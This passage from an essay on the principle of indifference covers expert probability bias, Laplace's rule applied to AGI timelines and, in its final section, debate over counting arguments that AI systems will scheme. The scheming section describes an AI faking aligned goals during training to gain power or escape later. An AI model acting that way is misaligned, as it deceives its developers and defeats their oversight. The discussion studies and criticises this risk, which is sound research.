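P is best when the probability of state 2 is above 0.6, Q is best when it is below 0.4, and R is best in between. Starr's criterion therefore ranks R last, although R guarantees 6 and is the Laplace choice.

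Mogensen and Thorstad examine another norm, robust satisficing, drawn from the work of Lempert and colleagues. In one version, the agent chooses the plan that is good enough, not necessarily best, under the largest share of distributions. If an expected utility of 5 is good enough, that plan is R. Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's criterion to an election in which each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing to one in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Vote-splitting between similar candidates is less of a problem in the second kind of election. But the result depends on the threshold. If good enough means 7, R fails under every distribution, while P and Q each pass under 30% of them.

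Both methods need a way to measure shares of distributions, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this measure is really a hidden probability. If it is, the agent faces Savage's objection that someone who has probabilities for the different distributions can average them into a single distribution. For two states, giving equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1 produces an average of 1/2, which is the probability the Laplace criterion assigns to each state.

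Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the answer that the measure is a probability only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. If an ignorant agent should instead hold the whole set, as de Cooman and Miranda recommend, the share of distributions that favour a plan is not a degree of belief in anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this answer is, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

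The answer does not work for scenarios, since exactly one state of the world is true. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that the charge of hidden probabilities is harder to avoid here, and robustness is more commonly used this way in practice. A planner who ranks plans by counting scenarios acts as if the scenarios were equally probable. Reporting the conditions in which a plan fails, as in the last step of Robust Decision Making, avoids the problem because it does not require counting scenarios.

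### Asking experts

Planners could instead ask experts how likely each scenario is, but the experts' answers also depend on the list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies in which people judged the probabilities of a set of events. The answers were biased towards 1/n, where n is the number of events on the list. Fox and Clemen suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and adjust them too little to reflect what they know.

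*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes one of the designs, in which people judged the probability that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. Equal weights on a list of two entries, Wharton and any other school, would give this event a probability of 1/2. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within the second entry did not raise the probability that people gave it. Listing the four schools separately, along with an entry for all remaining schools, significantly raised the total for schools other than Wharton. Equal weights on that list of six would give 5/6. The effect therefore came from the number of entries, not from reminding people of schools they might have forgotten.

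An older experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a related effect with lists of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some causes from the list, the probability people gave to "all other causes" should have risen by the full probability of the missing ones. It rose by less, and the rest went to the causes still on the list. The effect appeared in both novices and experts.

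In Fox and Clemen's studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. A recent replication suggests that effects of this kind are real but weaker than researchers first thought. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a related set of experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich with 603 participants in the United States. One version of an original question asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and another asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Espinosa (2025) reports in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that one of the replication's effects was consistent with the original estimate, seven were in the same direction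 but smaller, and two were not statistically different from zero.

These experiments measure how people form probabilities, so they cannot settle whether equal weights are rational. But they suggest planners should ask experts about more than one version of a list. If an expert gives flooding a higher probability when the questionnaire divides it into three kinds, some of that probability comes from the questionnaire rather than the expert's knowledge of floods.

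## AI forecasts that start from a uniform prior

Some forecasters have tried to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive while assuming almost nothing about how AI works. They start from a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every value that an unknown probability could have. Some arguments that future AI systems will deceive their developers also rely on giving equal weight to each goal a system might have.

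### The rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. The answer, known as the rule of succession, treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and gives equal weight to every p between 0 and 1. For an event that has never happened, the derivation has three steps:

1. If the chance of success is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(N + 1).
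2. By the same reasoning, the chance of N + k failures in a row is 1/(N + k + 1).
3. Dividing 1/(N + k + 1) by 1/(N + 1) gives the chance that k more failures follow the first N, which is (N + 1)/(N + k + 1). The chance of at least one success in those k trials is therefore

k/(N + k + 1)

After N failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). This is the fraction of successes we get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the N real failures.

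In 2021, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually said to have begun at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, which makes 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI in the following 16 years, by the end of 2036, is

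16/(64 + 16 + 1) = 16/81 ≈ 20%

Davidson used this figure as a starting point and then argued that it was too high.

### What counts as a trial

Before any failures, the rule gives a k/(k + 1) chance of success within k years. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. But ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson argues that a prior so optimistic at the start is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

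The other objection is that nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length for a trial. The table shows what the rule gives for three lengths:

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |

A uniform prior over the monthly chance of success differs from a uniform prior over the yearly chance, just as equal weights on specific volume differ from equal weights on density. The two priors give quite different early forecasts, but by 2020, after 64 years of failure, the forecasts are nearly the same.

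Other choices still have a large effect. In Davidson's calculations, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 7% if the count starts with the industrial revolution in 1800. It rises to 43% if the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The chance is 71% if each year of one researcher's work counts as a trial, because the field was growing so fast that a large share of all the trials would fall between 2020 and 2036.

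Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, try to remove the dependence on the length of a trial. They imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. After a time T without a success, the chance of no success in a further time t is

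1/(1 + t/T)

With T = 64 and t = 16, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 80%. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 20%, whether the forecaster measures time in months or years.

This does not correct the excessive optimism. One month into AI research, the formula would have given a 92% chance of AGI within the following year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula performs particularly badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

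The formula also doesn't specify whether T should be calendar time or total research effort. Switching from years to months leaves t/T unchanged because it multiplies every duration by 12, but switching to researcher-years can change the ratio, since recent decades had more researchers and so count for more than earlier ones. A forecaster needs some reason to prefer one measure, as with the tossed stick in Bertrand's problem.

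### Adding a little information

Davidson kept the rule but replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year with a lower one, called the first-trial probability. If this is 1/X, and the forecaster still imagines one earlier success, the chance of success in the next k trials after N failures is

k/(N + k + X − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson's preferred value was 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by 2036.

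The value of 300 came from reference classes, which are groups of past projects or events that resemble AGI in some way. One class consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success within a century, which Davidson considered conservative for this class. An optimistic value of 1/50 implies a 50% chance within 50 years. Davidson called the arguments from reference classes "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could choose a number at least three times higher or lower.

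This method also stops the forecast from depending on whether trials are counted in months or years. A forecaster might decide from past projects that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of work on it. Counting in months instead of years then gives more trials but a lower chance of success in each, and the two effects cancel.

The record of failure matters much less when the yearly chance of success starts at 1/300. 64 failures then cut it only to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they cut it from 1/2 to 1/66. Most of the scepticism in the 4% estimate therefore comes from a judgement about how long such projects take, and very little from AI researchers' lack of success so far.

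Davidson's wider model also counted each given percentage increase in research effort or computing power as a trial. With central assumptions, the research-effort trials gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and the computing-power trials gave 15%. The model started with a weight of 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The combined chance by 2036 was 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%.

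Giving the three kinds of trial equal weight has the same weakness as Sinn's answer to Savage's urn problem, because the result depends on how many measures of progress the forecaster thought of. Davidson acknowledged that he chose the weights by intuition.

Treating every trial as equally likely to succeed is also unrealistic. If AGI requires several steps in sequence, success is almost impossible at first and becomes more likely later. Davidson tested models with sequential steps and found that, after a few decades, their estimates for the next trial were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The estimates were close because the models included no information about how many steps remained. A forecaster who knew that most of the steps were complete would get a very different estimate.

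### What "not yet" leaves out

If 2026 ends without AGI, that will make 70 years of failure. Laplace's rule will then give a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 20%, and the version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 will give less than 3%. Every year without AGI lowers both figures, however much AI improves that year.

AI has improved very quickly in those six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

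One problem with time horizons as a measure is that tenfold increases are not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler finds that errors in the estimates of human working time could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. None of this affects the 2021 forecast, because a prior based only on whether AGI exists gives the same answer for a horizon of one hour as for one of 27 hours.

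Forecasters who use such evidence disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

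Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, close to what Laplace's rule gave in 2021 for 2036. This is probably a coincidence, since the experts had far more information and were judging a different definition of AGI. Their estimates may be too cautious. The survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

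In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, mainly because METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) also describes a "strong update towards shorter timelines", because AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised.

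Davidson's 2021 report deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is getting there. Davidson thought then that this made the near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were still far from AGI. Leaving that evidence out now probably makes them too low. This does not refute the report, which offered its estimates as a prior to update with other evidence, but anyone who still used its 8% estimate without updating would be ignoring most of what is known about AI.

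### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI might pretend during training to have the aims its developers want, in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and thinks that most of the reasons for expecting it rest on some version of a "counting argument":

- To earn high reward in training without scheming, an AI needs fairly specific goals.
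- A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later.
- More of the possible high-scoring AIs are therefore schemers, so, other things equal, training will probably produce one.

The argument bases the probability of getting a schemer on the number of possible schemers. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer justify giving that outcome substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it. He admits this is "not especially principled".

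Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that both versions depend on the principle of indifference, and that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. If each function were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

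Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers produced bad networks by rewarding them for failing on new examples. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though many of them are close to the good ones.

Defenders of the counting argument answer that functions are the wrong things to count. In a later exchange below the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and a preference for simplicity amount to the same thing. Suppose a program is a string of 20 bits. If the first five bits are enough to specify a simple function, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings compute that function, while only one string computes a function that needs all 20 bits. Giving every string equal weight therefore strongly favours simple functions, such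 as the rule for addition, over much more complex ones, such as a table of arbitrary answers.

This is a good reply to the example about addition. It also shows how much the forecast depends on the partition. If we give equal weight to every function, we should expect networks to fail on new problems, but if we weight programs equally instead, we should expect them to succeed often. Real networks do succeed, which is evidence for something closer to the second forecast.

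The implications of simplicity for scheming are less clear. Byrnes points out that a program that leaves its goal to chance can be very simple, and that its developers would not want most of the goals it might end up with. A capable AI with any of those unwanted goals could still give the right answers in training, so good training results would not rule them out.

Another participant asks what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. The participant's example is an AI trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although an enormous number of other strategies would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes replies that the game-playing AI was far too limited to scheme. The example is therefore weak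 evidence about a system that understands its situation, but it does count against the general claim that training cannot pick out one goal from many.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes choosing the partition by explanatory order: if one variable explains another, we should apply the principle of indifference only to the first. This would help the counting argument if an AI's goals explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope, who discuss the proposal, think that behaviour explains goals instead, because a goal is just a convenient description of patterns in behaviour. But training explains both the behaviour and any goals the AI has, so on Huemer's proposal it seems we should not apply the principle to either.

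Carlsmith also thinks that the outcome depends on how training selects goals. Suppose that schemers outnumber other systems by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 (about 10³⁰ to 1). If each update to the network during training halved the number of schemers still possible, 100 updates would cancel that advantage, and they can take little compute. Training might select against schemers because their extra reasoning requires more computation. But if a schemer behaves exactly as its developers want and needs only a little more computation, training may have little to select against. The outcome depends much more on whether training can distinguish schemers from other systems than on how many of each there are.

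Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference does not by itself support such a low number, because it only shows that the count is no evidence either way. The estimate also depends on their claims about what networks learn easily. For example, they claim that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. Researchers can test claims like this by training networks and seeing what they learn.
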